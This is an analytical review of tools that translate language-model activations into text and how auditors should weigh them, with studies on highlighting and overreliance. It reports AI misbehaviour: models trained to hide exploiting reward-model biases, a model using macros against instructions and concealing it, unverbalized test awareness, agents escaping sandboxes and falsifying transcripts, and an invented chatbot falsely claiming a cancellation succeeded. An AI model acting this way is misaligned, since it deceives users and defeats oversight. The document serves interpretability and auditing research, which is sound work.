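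To measure how common such signs were, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether each explanation referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations did so. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97 per cent of the time.

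| Source of the transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Users of claude.ai who had opted in to training | Under 1% |

The 4 per cent for Claude Code came from two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The share was above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

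The percentages themselves mean little, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. Suppose every explanation had the same independent chance p of mentioning an evaluation. Then:

share counted as aware = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If each token's explanation had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of mentioning the claim, about 26 per cent of transcripts would have at least one mention in 50 tokens. With 500 tokens per transcript, 95 per cent would. Real explanations aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also call their 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only for comparisons. The rule also departs from their advice on repeated claims, since it counts a transcript after a single mention. The best defence of the rule is that it gives low figures for real use.

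On the blackmail test, the method also found less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in writing. Random sampling explains part of this, because the model's remarks about testing took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But the explanations didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to those remarks.

### Can anyone check a hidden belief?

Šekrst and Geld accept that explanations are useful as hypotheses, but object that the advice to treat them that way is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Auditors can test a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour by steering, by tracing the computation or by searching the training data. When the hypothesis is about a hidden belief, a concealed goal or strategic deception, they have no known answer to compare it with unless they planted one in a test model. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how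 someone arrives at a hypothesis from how they justify it. Šekrst and Geld argue that without an independent test, auditors can arrive at a hypothesis about a hidden belief but can't justify it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the belief can't be observed, but say they can make it more or less likely and see whether the NLA's output changes to match. They did this in three ways, and the evidence from each has different weaknesses.

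The comparison between tests and real use included a harder control, made up of real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These can look a lot like safety tests, yet few counted as aware, which is decent evidence that the NLA isn't just reacting to alarming subject matter.

For the steering experiment, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was undergoing testing and on a matched prompt without that statement. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations when they added this vector and fell when they subtracted it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the verbalizer was reading activations that contained the added vector. Stronger evidence came from three other evaluations, where subtracting the vector also made the model write less often about being tested.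 Whatever the vector represents, it seems to be connected to what the model writes on the subject.

The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about identifying a chemical compound became a prompt that opened "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab". Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several differences were within noise. The rewriting changed the prompts' format and tone as well as their realism, so this experiment does least to answer Šekrst and Geld's objection that the NLA may be detecting artificial prompts or benchmark formatting rather than a belief.

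The grader's examples strengthen that objection. It counted the phrase "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as a sign of awareness (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions), but not a phrase about the format of an Indian chemistry exam. A model could recognize the style of a famous benchmark without representing whether it is currently being tested.

A better experiment would separate a prompt's format from whether it is a test. Researchers could collect benchmark-style questions from real users and write chatty, realistic prompts with an explicit statement that they are part of a test. If measured awareness depended on the statement rather than the format, the case that the model believes it is being tested would be much stronger.

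Another option is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model asked this question can reread the whole context and draw conclusions it may not have drawn at the time, and because a deceptive model could lie. The verbalizer receives only one activation and is rewarded for encoding it fully, so they think it may report honestly even when the model wouldn't. Šekrst and Geld reply that a full encoding identifies a state completely without showing what the state does. They compare the verbalizer to people in psychology experiments who sincerely gave wrong reasons for their own choices.

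The three manipulations show that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use. This makes it useful for comparing two versions of a test, for instance to find out which one the model is more likely to recognize as a test. The results don't yet justify saying that the model in a particular transcript believed it was being tested.

### An AI system as the auditor

In the auditing-agent experiment, researchers planted the answer so that they could check what the auditors found. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided telling users to see a doctor.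 An auditing agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models.

According to Anthropic's announcement, agents without access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the response and found explanations that described the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases". The NLA's own training used only general text and didn't include the invented study, but its two halves started as copies of the test model, whose training had included it.

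NLAs raised the win rate of agents that had no access to the training data and of agents that could search all of it. They gave no benefit to agents that could search only the first stage of the data, because those agents typically searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* is therefore not quite right that NLAs only win when the training data is withheld, but it is right that the headline comparison applies to one condition.

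NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but they helped agents connect the habits to a common cause, which fits the advice to read for themes. The researchers also had help that an ordinary audit would lack. They read a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. They also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from model internals, so an agent could win by quoting an explanation in which the model appears to label its own behaviour. In this game such a quotation points to something true because the motive was planted, so win rates can't show how often an agent would report a hidden motive in a model that has none.

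Using an AI agent to read explanations mainly makes more checking practical. The agent can search a transcript for every name and quotation in hundreds of explanations, which a person would rarely bother to do. It can also question the model again and follow up on what it finds. Claims about motives remain hard to test, even for an agent with plenty of time.

AI readers' expectations also affect where they look. Agents that could search all of the training data seemed to assume that the fault came from later training and mainly searched there. They did worse than agents limited to the first stage. A Claude agent may also find NLA explanations especially credible because the verbalizer learned its style from another Claude model's summaries, though nobody seems to have tested this.

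Auditors can reduce the influence of persuasive prose by using software to count specific words instead of reading the explanations. In the language-switching case, the software counted the names of languages, so no human or AI had to judge whether the text sounded right. This worked because the researchers already knew which words to count.

Researchers can also apply NLAs to the AI reader. *eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with nlas*, a forum post, describes using them on AI monitors while they judged the work of other AI agents. On some datasets, the NLA output revealed the monitor's knowledge of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) better than its stated verdict did. The monitor's written reasoning was even more useful.

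### Use in production

By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In May, Anthropic had said that NLAs required too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, so the monitors presumably read only selected positions or use a method that needs less compute. At that scale, AI systems must do most of the reading.

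The change is happening because written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

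Other developers may not need anyone to read explanations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes, which are usually small classifiers trained to detect a particular property. AI reviewers and investigators come next, and then people. Because a probe produces only a score, it can't mislead anyone with an invented quotation or suggest a new hypothesis.

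Outside investigators have had even less evidence to work with. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and a message board, and that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so a way of reading activations would have been valuable despite its faults.

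### How the findings reached the public

Most people who see an NLA explanation see one that a researcher has already selected. The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presents its cases as interactive walkthroughs in which readers can click highlighted tokens in the transcript. Its opening samples are curated excerpts, with a note that the researchers added the emphasis. The researchers therefore chose which transcripts, tokens and passages readers see and which words are stressed.

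This is a reasonable way to present long and repetitive text, and the note about emphasis is honest. But it directs readers to the phrases that support the finding and away from the stray claims around them. Readers of excerpts see fewer of the tool's invented details than an auditor who reads whole explanations, so they have much less sense of how often it is wrong and are less able to adjust for it. The announcement does show the white jacket as an example of an error.

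System cards present findings in a similarly compressed form. The tool-result and language-switching cases first appeared in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, three months before the paper on NLAs. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the model that used macros against instructions and then set a variable suggesting that it hadn't, in a section headed "Unverbalized grader awareness in training transcripts". The heading is worded as if the awareness were established. akulakov quotes phrases from the verbalizer that appear in the card, such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and they are vivid enough that readers could repeat them without their context.

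The wording gets stronger as the findings move further from the paper:

| Subject | Paper | Announcement | Outside writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method | "Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations" | "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" | "inner monologue exposed" |
| The macro case | Explanations "suggest" reasoning about a grader | NLAs "revealed" thinking about how to avoid detection | "The model reasoned about deception internally" |
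| Awareness of tests | "NLA-measured awareness" | An explanation "reveals its suspicions" | "Claude is thinking it is being tested" |

The outside quotations come from *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, akulakov's newsletter, and a headline at the news site 36Kr that Šekrst and Geld cite. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* is otherwise sceptical and criticizes Anthropic for leaving problems out of the announcement, so even a careful writer can end up stating the tool's output as fact.

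Šekrst and Geld blame the announcement and describe the paper as careful, which is only partly right. The paper also states that explanations "show the model knows even numbers are rewarded", while the announcement says in places that NLAs "suggested" a belief and warns that claims about internal reasoning are hard to verify. The difference between the paper and the announcement is clearest in their titles and captions, the parts people repeat. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about a model's "true thoughts" will treat an explanation as testimony, or the absence of one as proof of innocence.

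*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* suggests questions that a company buying AI services could ask a developer that cites NLA results. The company could ask which layer the NLA read, what data it was trained on, and whether the auditors read the positions where behavioural tests had found a problem or only a sample. The most important question, according to the commentary, is whether the developer has ever used NLA output as a training reward. A model trained that way could learn to produce activations that yield harmless explanations, and an auditor could not detect this by reading the explanations.

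## Tests of highlighting, warnings and forced checking

An obvious way to show readers which parts of an explanation have been checked is to mark them. Experiments with code, chatbot answers, headlines and medical images show that marks change what people edit, believe and look at. Whether marks help people catch errors depends on what they measure and what readers assume about unmarked content. Another approach is to make people think before they see an AI system's advice, which reduces overreliance but doesn't remove it. None of these experiments used explanations of activations, and only those with images recorded where people looked.

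### Highlighting code that may need changing

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, with ten minutes for each. Every task came with AI-written code that contained errors. The programmers did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens the model had been least likely to write, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to change.

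The last kind of highlight came from a tally of edits, which the researchers call an edit model. For each task, six other programmers had already corrected the same code, and the researchers highlighted every token that at least four of them had changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about 200 characters in total.

| | No highlights | Tokens the model found unlikely | Tokens programmers tend to change |
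|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the second kind of highlight than with the first. The differences in tests passed were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind helped people fix more errors.

The edits show the effect of the highlights more clearly. Programmers left unchanged 35.3 per cent of the tokens highlighted by the edit model, compared with 53.5 per cent of the same tokens when they were not highlighted. For tokens highlighted for their low probability, the figures were 73.9 and 76.8 per cent, so those highlights had little effect on editing. One participant found them so frequent that they became noise.

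A model can assign a token a low probability just because several others would have worked equally well, as with the name of a new variable. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, highlights on low-probability tokens fell on correct words such as "class" and "return". The edit model highlighted only an extra "0", and deleting it made the code pass all the tests.

But deleting it left a mistake in a rare case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight submitted code with this mistake. The share was similar in the other groups, but these three submitted sooner. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest they may have relied on the highlight to show them everything that was wrong, though with only three people, the difference in timing could easily be chance.

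The edit model was also close to an answer key, which auditors don't have. They can compute whether each claim in an NLA explanation is score-dependent, but this is more like the model's token probabilities, which are easy to measure and only loosely related to error. Programmers liked a single number for the whole output even less. One objected that "if it is not 100 percent correct, we still need to debug it", and an auditor could object to an FVE for the same reason.

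### Colours and confidence labels on chatbot answers

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, showed IBM employees a question, an answer containing deliberate errors and a source text to treat as true. They ran two experiments with 104 people each. In the first, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and about half of the answer was wrong. Participants rated the plain answer, then six versions that showed how well each word or phrase matched the source. Some versions coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green, some coloured only the doubtful parts, and some added numbers.

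Colouring every phrase raised trust from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. The increase may be justified even though the answer was half wrong, because participants rated their trust in the AI system, and a system that flags its own errors may deserve more of it. The few participants who had at first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust after seeing the colours, which Do and colleagues take as a sign that the colours helped to calibrate trust. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, because people whose first ratings are unusually high tend to give lower ones next time.

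In the first experiment, participants found the answer easier to check when every phrase was coloured, but the difference was not significant in the second. They found the longer answers in the second experiment harder to check when every word had a number. These results are participants' opinions, since the researchers didn't measure whether anyone found more errors. The researchers also based the colours on a known correct text, so the colours were probably more reliable than a working tool's would be.

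Trust is a poor goal for an audit display. In *Hide or Highlight*, a study of 148 people, Do and Geyer (2025) found that hiding or blurring doubtful content earned more trust than highlighting it. In an audit, hiding or blurring that content would conceal how often the tool is wrong. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), an earlier paper from the group behind *Highlight All the Phrases*, links between an answer and its source raised trust without making accuracy easier to assess.

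Two other studies did measure whether people recognized wrong answers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts in a question that each part of an answer relied on. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize correct answers faster and more accurately, but when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people think it was right.

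Yao's (2026) master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, tested highlights on the words that had most influenced an AI system's verdict on a news item. People ended up agreeing with about 61 per cent of the wrong verdicts whether or not they saw the highlights. Adding a cue about the system's limits seemed to lower this rate and may also have lowered agreement with correct verdicts, but the statistical evidence for both effects is weak.

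These results seem to conflict with those from the programmers, who edited highlighted code more. But the useful code highlights pointed to probable errors, while those in *HoT* pointed to support and those in Yao's thesis to influence. The three experiments were very different, but one possible explanation is that marks of doubt prompt readers to look again, while marks of support lead them to stop. However, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

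Their own experiment tested labels for whole answers. Each of 5,151 people saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most answers had a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The arbitrary labels thus affected belief about as much as actual accuracy did, though neither effect was large. A high-confidence label raised belief in wrong answers as well as right ones.

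In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what a confidence label meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right or matched the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

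### Unmarked headlines look truer

Marking some items also affects how much people believe the unmarked ones. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines had a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. It also raised the perceived accuracy of the false headlines without a warning from 0.220 to 0.229, an increase the researchers call the implied truth effect.

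Both effects were tiny, perhaps because the warning was easy to overlook. In a second experiment, the researchers put a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. For a third group, the researchers also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE".

| Share people would consider sharing | False, stamped | False, unstamped | True, unstamped | True, stamped |
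|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stamps | | 29.8% | 40.9% | |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% | |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect and slightly reversed it. Sharing is not the same as believing, but people's answers about the unstamped headlines support the researchers' interpretation. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3 per cent thought that someone had checked and verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0 per cent when there were also "TRUE" stamps. The instructions had told them that unstamped headlines might be unchecked.

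Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a perfectly rational reader would also find unmarked headlines more credible. In a simplified version, a share π of headlines is true, fact-checkers check a share k of them, and they never make mistakes. If only false headlines get a stamp, the share of unstamped headlines that are true is:

π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − k))

In the experiment, π was 0.5 and k was 0.75, which gives 0.8. This matches what each person in that group saw: 16 true and 4 false headlines without stamps. When some true headlines were also stamped "TRUE", 4 true and 4 false headlines had no stamp, so a missing stamp gave no information about whether a headline was true.

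The same inference would mislead an auditor. Suppose a display searches the transcript for every name and quotation in an NLA explanation and marks the ones it can't find. Then k is close to 1 for names and quotations but 0 for claims about what the model was thinking. A reader who doesn't distinguish the two will trust the claims about the model's thinking as if the display had checked them.

The implied truth effect was about a third as large as the effect of a warning, but it applies to every false item without one, so it could outweigh the benefit of the warnings. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fewer than a third of false headlines get a warning, the warnings will increase belief in false news on average. Based on the figures from their first experiment, the threshold is nearer a quarter. They say the implied truth effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines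 are unchecked, so an auditor who knows how little a tool tests might be less affected.

### Marks on medical images

Radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew and colleagues (2012) tracked the gaze of 47 people with no medical training as they searched noisy images for a target. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the other items.

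When the marks showed where a target might be, people did better overall but missed unmarked targets more often than they did without marks. In a second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was and had no clear benefit or cost. People with marks looked at a smaller part of the image in both experiments, so gaze alone wouldn't have shown which display was harmful.

AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British study that tracked radiologists' gaze on colon scans. Marks drew their eyes to polyps sooner but also made them spend longer on the scans. This may not contradict Drew and colleagues, because someone can spend longer on an image and still look at less of it. Trained radiologists may also search more systematically than novices, though training didn't stop some mammography readers from missing unflagged cancers.

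Highlighting could have the same effect when auditors read text. If a display marks a few phrases in each of fifty explanations, the auditor may read only those phrases.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

A display can also delay the AI system's output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time.

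Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had one of three designs meant to force them to think. They had to answer first and could then revise, or they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click a button to see it. The table covers only the choice of ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced thinking |
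|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did much better on the same meals. Forced thinking recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. It made no significant difference across all meals, which suggests that people also used good suggestions a little less.

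The results of the three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than simply waiting. The evidence that people liked the forced designs less is also weaker than the experiment's summary suggests. People found these designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their average ratings for preference, trust and difficulty were not significantly different. The stronger evidence is a correlation in which people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a tool that auditors enjoy using may not be the one that protects them best.

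Other experiments show that answering before seeing the AI's advice does not always stop people from accepting wrong advice. The intensive-care physicians chose a dose first and rejected most of the unsafe recommendations. But participants in the student-dropout experiment also answered first, and those without AI experience still switched to most of the wrong suggestions that came with written reasons. Yao's participants answered first too, and they ended up agreeing with most of the wrong verdicts. The physicians probably did better because they had good grounds for their first answer.

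An auditor can form a well-founded first view of a transcript, such as whether the model did anything deceptive, but not of an activation. People may also take a careless first look if they know that help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) raise this possibility in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* for radiologists who read a mammogram unaided before they see the computer's marks.

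### Lessons for a display

A mark has to show what was tested. "Supported" could mean that the transcript agrees with a claim, that the fidelity score depends on it, or that an intervention confirmed it, and a claim can pass one of these tests and fail the others. In Dingeto's story about Mia, green marks for words the score depended on would have gone to three false words and not to the only true one. Given how Warren and colleagues' interviewees understood "confidence", many readers would take the green to mean "true".

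Unmarked text is never neutral, so untested claims need their own label. But the display must also stay readable, and participants in *Highlight All the Phrases* struggled when every word had a number. One label per claim is a reasonable compromise, but it requires agreement on what the claims are. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) shows how people and language models divide the same text into facts differently. Even "her car" causes trouble if it isn't clear whose car it is. NLA explanations contain many unclear references like this, so two checkers could label the same sentence differently.

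Marks that are often wrong can also be worse than no marks. Let s be the share of false claims that a display flags, a the share of flagged false claims that the reader then rejects, r the share of unflagged false claims that the reader still catches, and u the share that the reader would catch without any marks. The marks help only if

s × a + (1 − s) × r > u

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader catches half of all false claims unaided and rejects every claim that the display flags. If the display flags 40 per cent of the false claims and the reader stays just as alert to the rest, the share caught rises from 50 to 70 per cent. If the reader stops checking unflagged text, it falls to 40 per cent. Too many false alarms would also lower the share caught, because readers learn to ignore the flags, as some of the programmers did.

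Developers can measure s by planting false claims about the input in explanations and counting how many are flagged. To measure r, they would have to watch auditors use the display and count the unflagged errors the auditors catch.

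## A display that shows what the score supports

An auditor's display could label each claim in an explanation with the tests it has passed. Nobody appears to have built the design proposed below, though researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to such a display with a table for one explanation of the text about Korean historical records. Each row is a claim, and the columns give its level of detail, whether the input supports it, whether it is at least related to the input, how many neighbouring explanations repeat it, and how much the reconstruction error changes when it is deleted. But the table covers only claims about the input, which an auditor could look up anyway. A working display also needs rows for claims about the model, and tests to fill them in.

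### Conditions for treating an explanation as evidence

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions. The first, independence, requires researchers to check at least a sample of the claims about what a state does, using a test that the claims could fail and that the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to. Steering the model qualifies, but the NLA's own reconstructor doesn't, because it trained alongside the verbalizer. They would give a claim more credit the more of its predictions about the model's behaviour come true.

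They also want identifying and characterizing clauses in separate fields, because the reconstruction score can support only the identifying ones. In their example about apologies, one field would contain "active on words such as 'sorry'" and the other "softens bad news". The second clause would count as a hypothesis until someone tests it.

The last condition is that standards should be higher when a mistake would have worse consequences. Separate fields and a printed error rate may be enough for someone looking for ideas. In an audit, a characterizing clause should pass an intervention test before it enters the record. Šekrst and Geld would print the NLA's known rate of false claims beside its FVE, and treat the false-claim rate as a lower bound on the chance that an uncheckable claim is wrong.

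"Lower bound" seems too strong. Šekrst and Geld concede that checkable and uncheckable claims may have different error rates, and the rate for uncheckable claims could be lower or higher. Broad claims about the input are also false less often than specific ones, so the display could show the error rate for checkable claims of similar breadth and label it a starting guess.

The rate also has to be measured on the NLA in use. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.7 per cent of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 92.6 per cent for the released one. Over time, auditors could replace the guess with a track record, such as how many of the last 200 claims about a state's role correctly predicted the effect of steering.

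### From an explanation to a table

A language model first splits the explanation into claims. The display should show the verbalizer's original wording beside each claim, because splitting a sentence can change its meaning.

The claims then go into three groups: claims about the input text, claims about what information the state contains, and claims about the state's role, meaning what it makes the model do and why. Bazzani and Mossing similarly separate claims about the text, claims about what comes next, and claims that nobody can check. Their method for checking claims about what comes next is worth copying. In the training stage that rewards truth, the judge compares the explanation's predictions with four sampled continuations of the text, each up to 40 tokens long. An auditor can run the model several times from the same point and count how often a predicted word appears. A correct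 prediction is evidence about what the state contains, though it doesn't show that this particular state produced the word.

Next, the software measures how much the score depends on each claim. It needs several explanations of the same activation, since their wording varies. In each explanation, it changes one claim at a time to a false alternative and recomputes the score. It should try several alternatives per claim, and also change claims that state the same fact together. The result for a claim is the average drop in score across the explanations that contain it.

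The software then repeats these measurements with an independent reconstructor, to catch private codes. If an NLA's developers kept their early checkpoints, the software can use the reconstructor from the end of the imitation stage, which was trained only on Claude's summaries and not on the verbalizer's output. This reconstructor would be less accurate than the finished one. It could also share tendencies to invent details that the verbalizer learned from the same summaries, so a reconstructor trained on descriptions from another source would be a better check.

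The software checks claims about the input by searching the transcript or by using a judge model that must quote its evidence. It also counts how many explanations of neighbouring tokens repeat each claim, and the display shows the raw count.

Sparse autoencoder features offer a rough check on claims about what the state contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA explanations and the features active at the same point, but they note that the agreement is hard to measure because the explanations are often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for reward could support the claim that an activation relates to reward, but not the claim that even numbers earn a reward.

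### Testing a claim about a state's role

A recent experiment shows what a steering test could look like. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such models often check their work in paragraphs that open with "Wait" or "Hmm". The NLA explained activations at paragraph breaks, and the last paragraph of each explanation predicted what the model would write next.

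Vitenko replaced that last paragraph with one of two templates. The doubt template predicted a sentence like "Wait, let me double-check that." The continue template predicted the next step of the calculation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into vectors, and Vitenko added the difference to the model's activation once, scaled to a quarter of the activation's length. The model then wrote 60 more tokens. The table gives the share of continuations whose next paragraph began with doubt, for 200 breaks of each kind:

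| Position of the break | No steering | Doubt template | Continue template | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

The doubt edit made the model express doubt much more often where it normally wouldn't, and the continue edit made it express doubt less often where it normally would. A random vector did neither. The design is good because each edit could have failed where the other was expected to work.

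The result is better evidence about the edits than about the verbalizer's original words. The doubt template contains "Wait", and the count includes such words, so the vector may simply have made "Wait" more likely. Vitenko also didn't test whether the templates would work without the rest of the explanation.

Anyone copying the method has to keep the strength small, because at higher strengths even the edits meant as controls suppressed doubt. A test can be useful even when the fidelity score is low. This NLA had an FVE of 0.63 on web text and chats but only 0.30 on reasoning text, where the edits still worked.

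A harder problem is finding a behaviour that distinguishes the claim from its alternative. For example, "the model is hiding the error" and "the model did not notice the error" both predict that the model will not mention the error, so counting silent answers wouldn't separate them. If the auditor can't think of a situation in which the two would lead to different behaviour, the display should print "no test available".

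### Four claims worked through

In this invented example, a customer asks a chatbot to cancel a hotel booking. The cancellation tool returns an error, and the chatbot replies that it has cancelled the booking. An NLA explains the activation at the last token before the reply. Its explanation has a normalized score of 0.82, on Dingeto's scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and contains four claims:

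- A customer-service chat about cancelling a hotel booking.
- The customer wrote "I booked the Lakeside Inn last week".
- The model has registered that the cancellation failed.
- The model will claim success because it does not want to disappoint the customer.

The full table might look like this:

| Claim | Kind | Score drop, own reconstructor | Score drop, independent reconstructor | Transcript | Repeated at nearby tokens | Test on the model | Label |
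|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | Input | 0.06 | 0.06 | Found | 10 of 10 | | Matches transcript |
| Lakeside Inn quotation | Input | 0.07 | 0.02 | Not found | 1 of 10 | | Not in transcript |
| Both of the above, changed together | Input | 0.24 | 0.20 | | | | |
| Registered the failure | State | 0.03 | 0.03 | Tool did fail | 6 of 10 | Probe: 96% for "failed" | Information present, use untested |
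| Does not want to disappoint | Role | 0.05 | 0.02 | Cannot settle it | 3 of 10 | Steering: no clear effect | Hypothesis, no support from one test |

The claim about disappointing the customer would go in a separate field, under a heading such as "What this state might do". Eight columns are too many to read for every claim, so auditors would normally see only the claim and its label, and could click to see the numbers.

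The quotation, which the customer never wrote, has the largest drop of any single claim with the NLA's own reconstructor. A display that marked large drops as "verified" would therefore rate this invented quotation highest. The drop is much smaller with the independent reconstructor, which suggests that the quotation works partly as a private code. The true claim about the hotel booking has a drop of only 0.06 because the quotation also mentions an inn. When both change, the independent reconstructor's score falls by 0.20. A small drop is therefore not evidence that a claim is false.

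The transcript shows that the tool failed, but not that the model registered the failure. A probe, a simple classifier trained on other conversations labelled by whether the tool worked, gives a 96 per cent probability that the tool failed. This is decent evidence that the activation contains the information, but the model may not have used it.

To test the role claim, the auditor changes it to "the model is willing to disappoint the customer" and steers with the difference. If the claim is right, the chatbot should now admit the failure more often. In 50 continuations for each condition, it admits the failure 5 times without steering, 7 times with the edit and 6 times with a random vector. This result doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't refute it either, since even the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

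A score change alone is therefore not enough to label a cell "verified", even with an independent reconstructor, because a false detail can point any reconstructor towards the right subject. Denamganaï's proof about swapped words allows for worse cases. The score columns show only whether the reconstruction uses certain words, so the labels have to come from the transcript or from tests on the model, and each label should name its test.

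### Linear probes as a check

A linear probe predicts some property, such as whether a word has occurred in the text, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The explanation isn't part of its input, so persuasive wording can't affect the prediction.

Dingeto tested probes as a check on NLA claims, starting with the artificial stories about characters like Mia. One probe per slot read the activation, and the monitor flagged a claim if a probe was more than 90 per cent confident of a different answer. Of 1,200 claims about things the model had already read, 733 were false. The monitor flagged only 27 claims, all of them false. For 63 per cent of the claims, the probes' confidence was too low for a decision. The monitor missed more than 96 per cent of the false claims because the activation no longer held the facts in a form that a linear probe could read.

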